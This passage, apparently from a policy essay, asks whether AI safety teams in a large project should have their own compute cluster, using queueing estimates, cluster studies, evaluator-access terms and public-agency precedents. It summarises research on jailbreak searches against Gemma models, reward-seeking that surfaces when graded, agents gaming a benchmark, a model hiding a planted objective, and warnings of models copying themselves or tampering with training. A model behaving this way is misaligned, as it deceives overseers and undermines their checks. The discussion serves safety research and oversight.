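Evaluations arrive in bursts, because a new checkpoint sets off many at once. Suppose 40 ten-hour evaluations arrive together and no other safety jobs follow. On the separate cluster, four could start immediately in the idle blocks and the other 36 would start as blocks came free, at two an hour, so the last would wait about 18 hours. In the full pool, where ten blocks come free every hour, the last would wait about four hours, or about 20 if a training run held 80 blocks. Bursts therefore strengthen the case for pooling, except during the longest runs, when the two arrangements are about equally slow.

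The formula also assumes that the standard deviation of job lengths equals their mean. For other spreads, a common approximation multiplies the wait by (1 + *v*²)/2, where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If every job took exactly ten hours, *v* would be zero and the wait on the separate cluster would fall by about half. If 95% of jobs took two hours and the other 5% took 162 hours, just under a week, the mean would still be ten hours but the wait would rise to roughly four hours.

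The second mixture is closer to safety teams' work, which includes both short evaluations and long training experiments. An alignment run could occupy 12 of their 20 blocks, leaving eight for the evaluators. A large capability run causes the same problem in the pool, but in their own cluster the safety teams could settle it among themselves.

The assumption that each job uses one block also fails for large jobs. A job that needs 20 neighboring blocks gains little from first claim on single blocks scattered across the pool. HiveD's reserved cells address this problem. The scheduler has to collect blocks for such a job and keep them empty until it has enough.

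### Clearing room for a large run

The ByteDance scheduler that He and colleagues describe collects machines for a planned run in advance by keeping new jobs off them. A new job can still use those machines if a model predicts it will finish before the run begins. A longer job has to wait if there is no room elsewhere.

A capability run can therefore delay safety jobs before it begins. If the scheduler reserves 80 blocks four hours ahead, a ten-hour evaluation submitted during those four hours can't use any of them, even though many may be empty. Half-hour evaluations could still use the empty blocks until shortly before the run starts, so evaluators who can split their work into short jobs would be delayed much less.

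The same method could clear 50 blocks for a four-week alignment run. If the pool is full of jobs that last ten hours on average, the scheduler would need nearly seven hours to collect the blocks without preempting any jobs. The blocks already collected would sit empty during that time, for a total of about 190 block-hours. That is less than 1% of the 33,600 block-hours the run itself would use.

Owning enough machines for such a run would cost far more. Safety teams with 20 blocks would need another 30. If they did one four-week run every 13 weeks and didn't lend out the extra blocks, those blocks would sit idle for about 45,000 block-hours between runs. The idle-capacity objection is therefore strongest against a cluster sized for the safety teams' largest experiment. But the cheaper method depends on someone agreeing to clear half the project's blocks for safety work, and leaders would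 be least willing to do that during a shortage.

### What working clusters show

The best-known measurement of how many extra machines separation requires comes from Borg, the system that assigns Google's jobs to machines. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) used records of 15 groups of machines, each with at least 5,000, from one moment on October 1, 2014. In a simulator, they removed machines from each group until its work no longer fitted, to find the smallest number that could hold it. They then repeated this with production work, mostly long-running services such as Gmail and web search, on separate machines from everything else. With the work separated, the median group needed 20–30% more machines.

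Production jobs at Google reserved capacity for rare spikes in demand and seldom used it, so Borg ran other jobs on the unused part. Evaluators' demand has similar spikes.

Another simulation is closer to giving one team its own cluster. Verma and colleagues simulated private machines for each user whose jobs took at least 100 tebibytes of memory (roughly 110,000 gigabytes) and found that Google would need 20–150% more machines. They also found that ordinary programs ran about 3% slower on shared machines, a small loss compared with the machines saved.

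These percentages don't apply directly to a cluster of AI chips. Borg ran many small programs together on ordinary processors, and it could lend out the part of a machine that a job had reserved but wasn't using. Large language model jobs usually need whole GPUs. The simulations also measured how tightly jobs could be packed at one moment, not how long anyone waited. They are good evidence that separation can waste a lot of capacity when one group reserves machines for rare peaks, but they don't show how many GPUs a safety cluster would waste.

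Google's experience with quotas probably applies better. Many users bought more quota than they needed to protect themselves against future shortages, even though Google encouraged them not to and charged more for high-priority quota. A safety team that had once lost its chips would have the same motive to ask for too much. Its blocks may then sit idle because it doesn't trust the pool, rather than because it has too little work.

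At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluation jobs waited longest but used little GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that on Kalos, a cluster of 2,416 GPUs, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs from March to August 2023 and used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94%. Evaluations therefore used the equivalent of at most about 19 GPUs running continuously.

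Kalos resembled the pool with the long training run, except that evaluations went last instead of first. Power readings from the laboratory's GPUs also suggest that around 30% of them were idle, though some may have belonged to jobs that were loading data or recovering from a failure. Even a shared cluster like Kalos can evidently have idle chips and long queues at the same time if its rules keep waiting jobs off the idle chips.

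The engineers then shortened evaluations without buying hardware. They loaded each model separately from the tests, moved the scoring of answers off the GPUs, and spread the test questions more evenly. These changes let a set of evaluations finish up to 1.8 times as fast. A project whose evaluators complain of long queues might try the same before giving them more chips.

Meta's records are a little newer and cover a more varied mix of research. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of work, ending in 2024, on two clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 A100 GPUs. The clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilization, which their operators considered fully loaded, and any downtime caused excessive queues. These figures show that large shared research clusters can stay busy, but they don't show that a separate safety cluster would have been less busy. More recently, 93% of Alibaba's chips were claimed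 once low-priority jobs used the spare ones, which suggests that lending can raise use further.

On Meta's clusters, a failure in one team's job can also interrupt many others. Large jobs there tended to have high priority and small ones the lowest. When a large job fails after a hardware fault, the scheduler restarts it and may preempt (stop) hundreds of smaller jobs to make room. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, which caused 548 preemptions. About 10% of all jobs on the larger cluster ended in preemption from all causes. Preemptions caused by restarts after hardware failures accounted for 16% of the computing lost to those failures.

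Evaluations would be among the small jobs in such a pool. Unless the project gave them high priority or a guaranteed share, a faulty capability run could interrupt them repeatedly, even though nobody had decided to take chips from the safety teams. A separate cluster would prevent this completely, and a pool could prevent most of it by barring other jobs from preempting those within the safety quota.

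### How much would evaluators leave idle?

If evaluations need as little computing as they did in Shanghai, the idle-capacity objection hardly applies to them. A project could give its evaluators four times the 0.8% that they used on Kalos, or about 77 GPUs in a cluster of that size. On average, three-quarters of those GPUs would be idle, which is 2.4% of the cluster. That is a small share to leave idle in exchange for quick results before the project decides whether to continue training.

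But the Shanghai figure comes from quality tests in 2023. Tests for dangerous abilities may now involve many AI agents working for hours or days, so a project today would have to measure its own demand before choosing a cluster size. The 0.8% also excludes fine-tuning and alignment runs. It supports a small cluster for evaluators, but is little help in judging a cluster with a fifth of the project's chips.

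Safety teams could also fill their idle chips with less urgent work. The wait for urgent jobs would then depend heavily on how long the filler jobs ran. If ten-hour jobs filled the four idle blocks on the 20-block cluster and nobody could stop them, urgent jobs would wait 2.5 hours on average, the same as in the pool with the long training run. If the filler jobs lasted half an hour, one of the four would usually finish within several minutes, so urgent jobs would start only slightly later than if the blocks had been left idle.

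### Automated researchers as a source of demand

AI agents that do alignment research could supply many such short jobs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this kind of agent at Anthropic, using Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours, trying to train a small model to stop it.

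An agent began each attempt by reading a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a recent Nvidia GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Scores were combined across benchmarks, and a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

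For all ten behaviors, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience worked on seven of the behaviors, with up to eight hours for each idea they proposed. On those seven, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

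The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each group of agents was scored on the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods than that they are better researchers.

Training in the main experiments took only about 800 GPU-hours, or half a GPU-hour for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. That excludes scoring and the computing that ran the agents themselves. If each block in the 100-block project held 100 chips, the 15 blocks idle on a quiet day could in principle supply 800 GPU-hours in a little over half an hour.

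Chen and colleagues also ran larger versions that used much more computing time. Agents worked on a broader set of ten safety problems at once, first in a model with 32 billion weights and then in one with 72 billion. Each run used 12 agents with eight H100 GPUs apiece for seven days, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, again not counting the scoring. Fifteen idle blocks of 100 chips could support 15 such runs at the same time. A safety team with enough well-defined problems could therefore fill a large cluster without hiring many more people.

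The work also tolerates interruption. In the main experiments each method ran on one GPU for half an hour, so an eviction would lose about 15 minutes of one GPU's training on average. The agent started a new session for each attempt and kept its notes in a file between sessions. These properties would also let agents use idle capability chips in a common pool, so automated research doesn't clearly favor either arrangement. It mainly weakens the argument that chips reserved for safety would sit idle.

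It is less certain that the extra work would be worth much. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-weight model, the best method was found 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 attempts produced nothing better. Almost half of that run's computing therefore brought no improvement, though the cluster would have looked busy throughout. In audits of two of the behaviors, a mid-ranked method did roughly as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that returns flatten out, because they audited only four methods for each behavior.

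Agents can also improve a score without making a model much safer. When they tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for resistance to hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two similar benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. More chips would have helped the agents find more methods like this, but they needed a better set of tests, which people had to choose and check.

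In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, and recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23%. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas at a larger scale, on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea poorly, and they tried only one version of a key step.

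Both experiments used problems whose answers a computer could score. Much alignment research can't be scored this way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. A project might then become confident that a model was safe when it wasn't, which would be worse than wasting chips. If leaders judged the safety teams by how busy their chips were, the teams would have a reason to generate this kind of research faster than anyone could check it.

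The experiment most relevant to a frontier project needed an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody outside Anthropic had and which spare chips can't supply. Anthropic gave the checkpoint to Chen and colleagues, who had agents built on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

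## Access to the newest models

Anthropic could run that experiment because it already had the checkpoint. If a single project gave its safety teams plenty of chips but no current models, they would be like outsiders, who study whatever the developer has released. How much they would lose depends on how well findings about one model hold for the next.

### Do findings carry over?

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested this on four generations of Google's Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. Mitra used an automated search to find prompts that would get each model to give harmful answers. The search began with 400 harmful requests and combined them with tactics such as role-play and with simple codes that disguise the text. It kept the best attack for each combination of tactic, code and type of harm, then altered and recombined these attacks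 for 200 rounds. A separate AI model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

At the end of the search, 21% of the attacks kept for the first generation drew a harmful answer, compared with 19% for the second, 34% for the third and 12% for the fourth. A safety team that had tested Gemma 2 and assumed its successor would be at least as safe would have been wrong, especially about misinformation, where the rate rose from 17% to 80%.

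Mitra then replayed each set of attacks against the other generations, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them still drew harmful answers. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 2.4% of the time, about a fifth of the success rate of a fresh search. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a search tuned to one model will do best on that model. But an attacker would also start a fresh search, so a team that tested Gemma 4 only with its old attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

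Mitra ran the search only three times per model, which is too few for statistical significance, and a larger AI judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The models also differed in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to handle images, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The result also depends on the measure, because old attacks often got past a refusal on a different generation but rarely produced harmful answers.

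All of this took about 60 GPU-hours. Testing a frontier model would take far more, but for models of this size the main obstacle to retesting is getting access to the new model, which a bigger cluster would not help with.

Methods for making models safer may carry over between models better than attacks do. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a method that finds a direction in a model's internal values associated with safe behavior and builds it into the weights. Swapping these directions between two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, made both safer, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. The swap was possible only because the two models have the same internal width, and both belong to the same generation.

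Models usually differ more than that. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), which studies image generators, explains that a safety direction can't simply be copied from one model to another because each arranges its internal values differently. The researchers instead run the same harmless prompts through both models, learn how one set of values corresponds to the other, and convert the direction. This kind of transfer saves a good deal of work because it requires no unsafe examples from the new model, but researchers still need access to that model to read its internal values.

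Evidence from larger models is mixed. Anthropic's agents found training methods that held up at larger scale in one experiment but not clearly in another. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that reading a model's written reasoning, which now works well for catching misbehavior, may become less reliable with different training methods or further scaling. They built a set of tests to track this. A project would have to repeat such tests on each new model, because a good result for the old one might no longer hold.

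### Dangers that appear during training

Some tendencies grow while a model is still in training, so even prompt access to the finished model comes late. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied a tendency they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. (The grader is the program that scores its work.)

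To measure this, the researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune them on invented documents with opposite messages. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards a certain style of computer code and a developer that prefers another style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then ask both copies to write code and calculate

*grader gap* = *r*₁ − *r*₂

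where *r*₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader rewards, and *r*₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its developer prefers. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with its developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues measured several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

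An evaluator who saw only the finished model could miss this, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is grading it. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints during training.

Their study also included work that a safety team could do on its own cluster, without the newest model. To validate the method, they tried it on openly available models whose tendencies they knew. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 checkpoints had to come from OpenAI, which had released o3 more than a year before the study appeared.

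Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint that outsiders usually test. Apollo also warns that, long before release, a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to place its own staff inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, but testing the finished model could not have prevented an attack that happened earlier in development.

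Delays in access make safety research less useful even when the safety teams eventually get the model. If a project replaces its best model every 17 weeks and an alignment study takes six weeks, a team that starts at once has results for the last 11 weeks before the model is replaced. If the team gets its copy six weeks late, it has results for only the last five.

### Levels of access

A team may be able to send prompts to the newest model without being able to inspect its internals. The level of access a team needs depends on the kind of safety work it does.

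| Level of access | What it allows | Safety work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Sending prompts and reading answers | Tests of ordinary behavior and of the released safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Seeing what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Internal activations | Reading, and sometimes changing, the values that the model computes as it works | Interpretability research, and building detectors for monitors |
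| Fine-tuning | Training a copy further | Tests of whether a bad habit can return, and measurements like the grader gap |
| Full weights | Running and altering a copy on the team's own machines | Tests cut off from the rest of the project, and methods that no existing interface supports |
| Checkpoints during training | Any of the above before the model is finished | Finding out when a tendency appears, and advising whether to continue training |

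Queries alone can miss a hidden problem. In an experiment on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gave Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, a secret objective of scoring well with the program that rates answers during training. The model hid this from automated testers, and simple methods that relied only on its answers failed to uncover it. But a pattern related to reinforcement learning showed up in the model's internal activity. Researchers had identified that pattern in the original Llama, and the tool made for that model still worked on the fine-tuned version. The experiment covers a single model with a planted objective, and objectives that arise naturally may be harder to find.

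A project can provide most of these levels without handing over the weights. It can keep the model on its own machines and build an interface that returns activations or accepts data for fine-tuning. Safety teams with a guaranteed share of the common pool could work this way, but somebody has to update the interface for every new model, and its operators can see what the safety teams are investigating. Researchers who invent a method that the interface doesn't support also have to ask for changes and wait.

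Checkpoint access describes how early a team can get access to a model, while the other five levels describe how deep that access goes. A safety team could have the full weights of last year's model but only be able to query the one in training. A promise of "model access" therefore has to specify both the level of access and the models it covers, including unfinished ones.

### Fitting a large model onto older chips

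Permission to copy a model is of little use if the safety teams' machines can't hold it. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, the size of Mistral Large 4, takes about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A machine usually has eight chips. With 80 gigabytes per chip, it holds 640 gigabytes, which is 410 too few. With 141 gigabytes per chip, as on Nvidia's H200, it holds 1,128, which is enough for the weights.

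The newer machine has only 78 gigabytes left over, or slightly less than 10 per chip. The model uses this space as working memory, mostly for a record of the text it is processing. The record grows when tasks are long or when several run at once, so a single machine would have little memory to spare for tests in which AI agents work for hours.

Other uses of the same model need different amounts of memory. The table gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the model, not counting working memory.

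| Use of a model with 1.05 trillion weights | Memory | 80 GB chips | 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at 4 bits per weight | 525 GB | 7 | 4 |
| Running it at 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 14 | 8 |
| Running it at 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 27 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning every weight, at 16 bytes each | 16,800 GB | 210 | 120 |

A team with older machines has two ways around the limit. It can split the model across two machines, which slows the model down unless the network between them is very fast. Or it can compress the weights to 4 bits so that the model fits on one machine. Compression changes the weights slightly, though, so the team would be testing a somewhat different model from the one the project uses. That may be good enough for developing a method, but it is a poor basis for telling a board that the real model is safe.

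The Center for AI Safety's small cluster, for example, has 80 chips. If each holds 80 gigabytes, the cluster could run five copies of this model at 8 bits, with two machines per copy, but it could not fully fine-tune even one copy.

A dedicated cluster also becomes less useful as models grow, even if it keeps all its chips. Twenty machines with 640 gigabytes of memory each can run 20 copies of a model with 525 billion weights stored at 8 bits each. When the project moves to a model twice as large, each copy needs two machines, so the cluster can run ten. After another doubling, each copy needs four machines and the cluster can run five, so the safety teams can do only a quarter as many tests at once as they could at the start.

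The remedy is either a regular supply of new chips or a guaranteed share that covers the project's newest machines. The Superalignment team had neither and was reportedly left with OpenAI's oldest cluster.

### Protecting a second copy

The safety teams' cluster can be in the same building as the project's other machines and load models from the same storage. If it is elsewhere, the project has to send the weights there and protect them in both places.

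Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, 1,050 gigabytes of weights take 84 seconds to send. A thief could copy them just as quickly, so a project might limit all traffic leaving the machines that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, stealing the whole model would take almost ten days, which gives the security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. But the safety teams' copy would take just as long to reach the second site. To deliver it sooner, the project would have to open a faster route, which an intruder might also find. Couriers could carry encrypted drives instead, but the project would then have to trust more people.

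The second site also needs its own guards, administrators and security monitoring. If each site had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of losing them from at least one would be almost 4%. The increase could be larger if the safety teams had to secure their own site.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a second secure site would be expensive. When OpenAI raised the security of its research environments in the summer of 2026, the work brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. A second site with the same models would have to meet the same standard, and until it did, the safety teams couldn't run the newest model on the chips there.

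Most of this risk comes from the distance between the sites, not from the safety teams' control over the machines. A dedicated cluster inside the project's main security boundary would add far less risk, and the teams could still choose what runs on it. The case for a distant copy is strongest if the project's leaders might cut off access, because the safety teams would keep at least the last model they had received, although it would become less useful for judging new models over time.

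### Monitoring beside the model

Monitors that read a model's activations have to run beside the model, even if the safety teams' machines are elsewhere, because they need far more data than monitors that read text.

One layer of a large model might produce 16,000 values, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). At 2 bytes per value, that is 32 kilobytes per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text. If the project's models produce 100,000 tokens a second, sending one layer's activations to a distant safety cluster would require about 26 gigabits a second, and sending 100 layers' activations would require about 2,560 gigabits a second. Sending only the text would require about 3 megabits a second.

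A detector on the same machines as the model can read the model's activations in place. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated a 20% compute overhead for monitoring, which includes both detectors that read activations and AI investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning in suspicious cases. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so monitoring competes with OpenAI's other uses of its chips.

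The investigators probably account for most of the 20%. For each token, a simple detector does one multiplication per value, or about 16,000 for one layer, while a large model does many billions. If OpenAI's detectors are this simple, they use very little compute. A single project could therefore run the detectors beside the model and the investigators on a safety cluster, since the investigators mostly read text and OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes rather than instantly.

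Under this division, the 12 blocks of monitoring that go with 60 blocks of inference would fill more than half of a 20-block safety cluster. A change in policy can also increase the demand for monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring used to focus on the internal use and reinforcement learning of frontier models, and left out some of the training and evaluations that it now covers. On August 7, OpenAI extended it to all other use of Astra with tools. A project that did the same would have to add chips for monitoring or take them from alignment research.

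Detectors also depend on early access to each model. Models arrange their internal values (activations) differently, and these values keep changing during training, so a detector trained on one model may not work on the next. The safety teams need activations from a new model before the project starts using it widely, so they can retrain and check the detectors. Owning a cluster does not give them this access or stop the project's administrators from switching off a detector that runs on the project's machines. To prevent that, the safety teams would need the sole right to change the detectors, and alerts that go directly to them.

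### What companies let outside evaluators see

The best evidence on how leaders grant access to unreleased models comes from the terms AI companies offer outside evaluators, who have sometimes received unfinished models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists the UK AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, among the organizations it worked with. It also says outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for release.

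The nonprofit METR says that in 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had two days at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment much worse than human researchers'. With so little time, wider access would not have helped them much.

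The September 2026 pledges were to give outside evaluators more lasting access, like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping its pledge. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

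These terms suit a team that judges the company's risk assessments, but would suit interpretability researchers less well, since it is hard to study how a model works without knowing its architecture. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is setting up three tiers, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish.

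Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies.

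OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and read records from training and monitoring, and within the agreed limits it sets its own priorities. This is valuable access to a model in training, but it covers a single run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones points out. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

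Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and see selected alignment tests. The announcement says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A more complete assessment is due in early 2027.

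The loudest complaints are about access to people and information. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

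These complaints are not about chips, and OpenAI is paying for the computing that Transluce uses. The evaluators' experience suggests that a developer can provide ample computing power but still restrict what people learn with it. In a single project, the safety teams would be employees, so leaders would have less reason to withhold trade secrets from them. But a project divided into compartments for security, like MAGIC, could easily develop its own lists of approved contacts.

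Restrictions on reporting may matter even more in a single project, which might keep its most capable models internal for months or years. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a single project's safety teams worked under the same rule, a similar committee would be the only body outside management to learn what they had found.

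## How other large programs reserve computers and instruments

A single AI project does not exist, so there is no record of whether its leaders would honor a reservation for safety work. But public agencies have long reserved computers and money for purposes that more powerful groups could crowd out, and some publish enough information for outsiders to check whether the reservations were honored.

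### Separate machines for the weather forecast

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs its official weather models on two matching supercomputers, Dogwood in Virginia and Cactus in Arizona. One produces the forecasts and the other is a backup. According to NOAA, each ran at 12.1 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) when it entered service, and the agency's research supercomputers in four other states had a combined 18 petaflops. Researchers apply for time on the research machines through a separate process, so a research job that overruns can't delay a forecast.

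If the evaluators in the 100-block project needed 20 blocks with the same protection against failure, a full duplicate would require the project to set aside 40. The forecasters have made some use of their spare capacity by lending it to developers. NCEP (2011), the group of centers that runs the models, described doing final development work on the backup machine of an earlier pair. Developers could then test a new model on a duplicate of the machine that would run it, which avoids the software differences that tend to build up between separate clusters.

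The forecasters have also received new hardware, which OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked. The 2011 machines ran at 0.072 petaflops each. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Completes Upgrade to Weather and Climate Supercomputer System* describes an upgrade that brought Dogwood and Cactus to 14.5 petaflops each, about 200 times the speed of one of the 2011 machines.

NOAA runs both forecasting and research computing, so its leaders could presumably give the forecasting machines to researchers for a week. The upgrades show that forecasters kept their reserved computing for more than a decade, but they don't rule out a brief suspension. Outsiders would probably notice a suspension within a day, because forecasts would be late or missing.

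The Defense Department makes a project prove that it needs its own machine. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) has five shared centers and pays for small systems at individual laboratories and test centers. HPCMP's *Dedicated HPC Project Investments (DHPIs)* lists the acceptable reasons, including work classified above secret, a need for real-time responses, and tests that connect the computer to physical equipment. HPCMP's *FY26 Solicitation for Interest in Submitting DHPI Proposals* limits applications to needs that none of the five shared centers can meet. Officials from the military services and defense agencies rank the applications, and only a few go on to a full proposal. The projects last two to four years, according to HPCMP's *Call for FY 2022 DoD Dedicated HPC Project Investment (DHPI) Proposals*.

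Under these rules, a safety team could justify separate machines for testing models without their safeguards, and perhaps for monitors that have to respond immediately. Interpretability research and most alignment runs would go to the shared centers. The main argument for a dedicated safety cluster is distrust of the people who run those centers, but that isn't a valid reason under the rules. The defense program is a good guide to when separation is technically necessary, but it offers no evidence that a reservation survives pressure from senior officials. Its officials can end a reservation by not funding the next machine, and outsiders might never find out if the work was secret.

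### Shares of the Energy Department's supercomputers

The US Energy Department is the best-documented example of dividing common machines into shares. It runs its largest supercomputers for open science at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, and divides the time among three programs. According to INCITE's policies (2024), up to 60% goes to INCITE itself, which is open to researchers from any country, and 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which serves the department's own mission. The directors of the two centers allocate the other 10%.

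For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects received time, according to the Oak Ridge center (OLCF, 2026). (A node is one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine.) INCITE is in roughly the position of a safety team, because it serves outsiders on machines that the department owns and could easily fill with its own work. But INCITE is also the main way the two centers carry out their mission, so their managers want it to succeed. Leaders of an AI project might not feel the same about a team whose results could delay a release.

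On Frontier, Oak Ridge's largest machine, the programs received these shares:

| Program | Standard share, 2023 | Delivered, 2023 | Standard share, 2024 | Delivered, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | 46.4% | 60% | 61.8% |
| ALCC | 20% | 37.6% | 30% | 28.1% |
| Directors' discretion, including the Exascale Computing Project | 20% | 16.0% | 10% | 10.1% |

In 2023 INCITE received less than four-fifths of its standard share, even though OLCF reports that it used 107.9% of its allocated hours. It fell short because it was allocated only 19.9 million node-hours, a third of the 59.8 million available on Frontier. Frontier had entered full production only in April, and the department had agreed to different amounts for that year. In the annual review, Oak Ridge was asked whether the division of time had followed policy and answered yes, with "minor modifications".

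The shortfall arose mostly because teams new to Frontier were slow to use their time. INCITE jobs normally get a small advantage in the queue, as if they had already waited one day. To help the teams catch up, the center raised this to five days from November 2023. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that from October 2024, INCITE projects that had used up their hours could continue to 125% of their allocation without the usual penalty.

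The people who control a scheduler will sometimes bend its rules in favor of the protected program. At Oak Ridge they had a good reason to, because the department asks every year whether each program got its time. An annual total would protect a safety team less well. If the team got very little from April to October and twice its share in November and December, the yearly figure might look acceptable, but the project might have released a model in August. The project has to measure the team's share over periods short enough to match the decisions that the team's work should inform.

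The center can also reserve time for large jobs. In 2024, at least 35% of the hours on Frontier were supposed to go to jobs that used a fifth or more of its nodes, and Abraham and colleagues report that such jobs got 57.55%. Unlike a quota of scattered chips, a similar rule in an AI project could protect large alignment runs. But it would favor large capability runs just as much unless the safety teams had their own target. Small evaluations would also wait longer.

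### Who changes the shares

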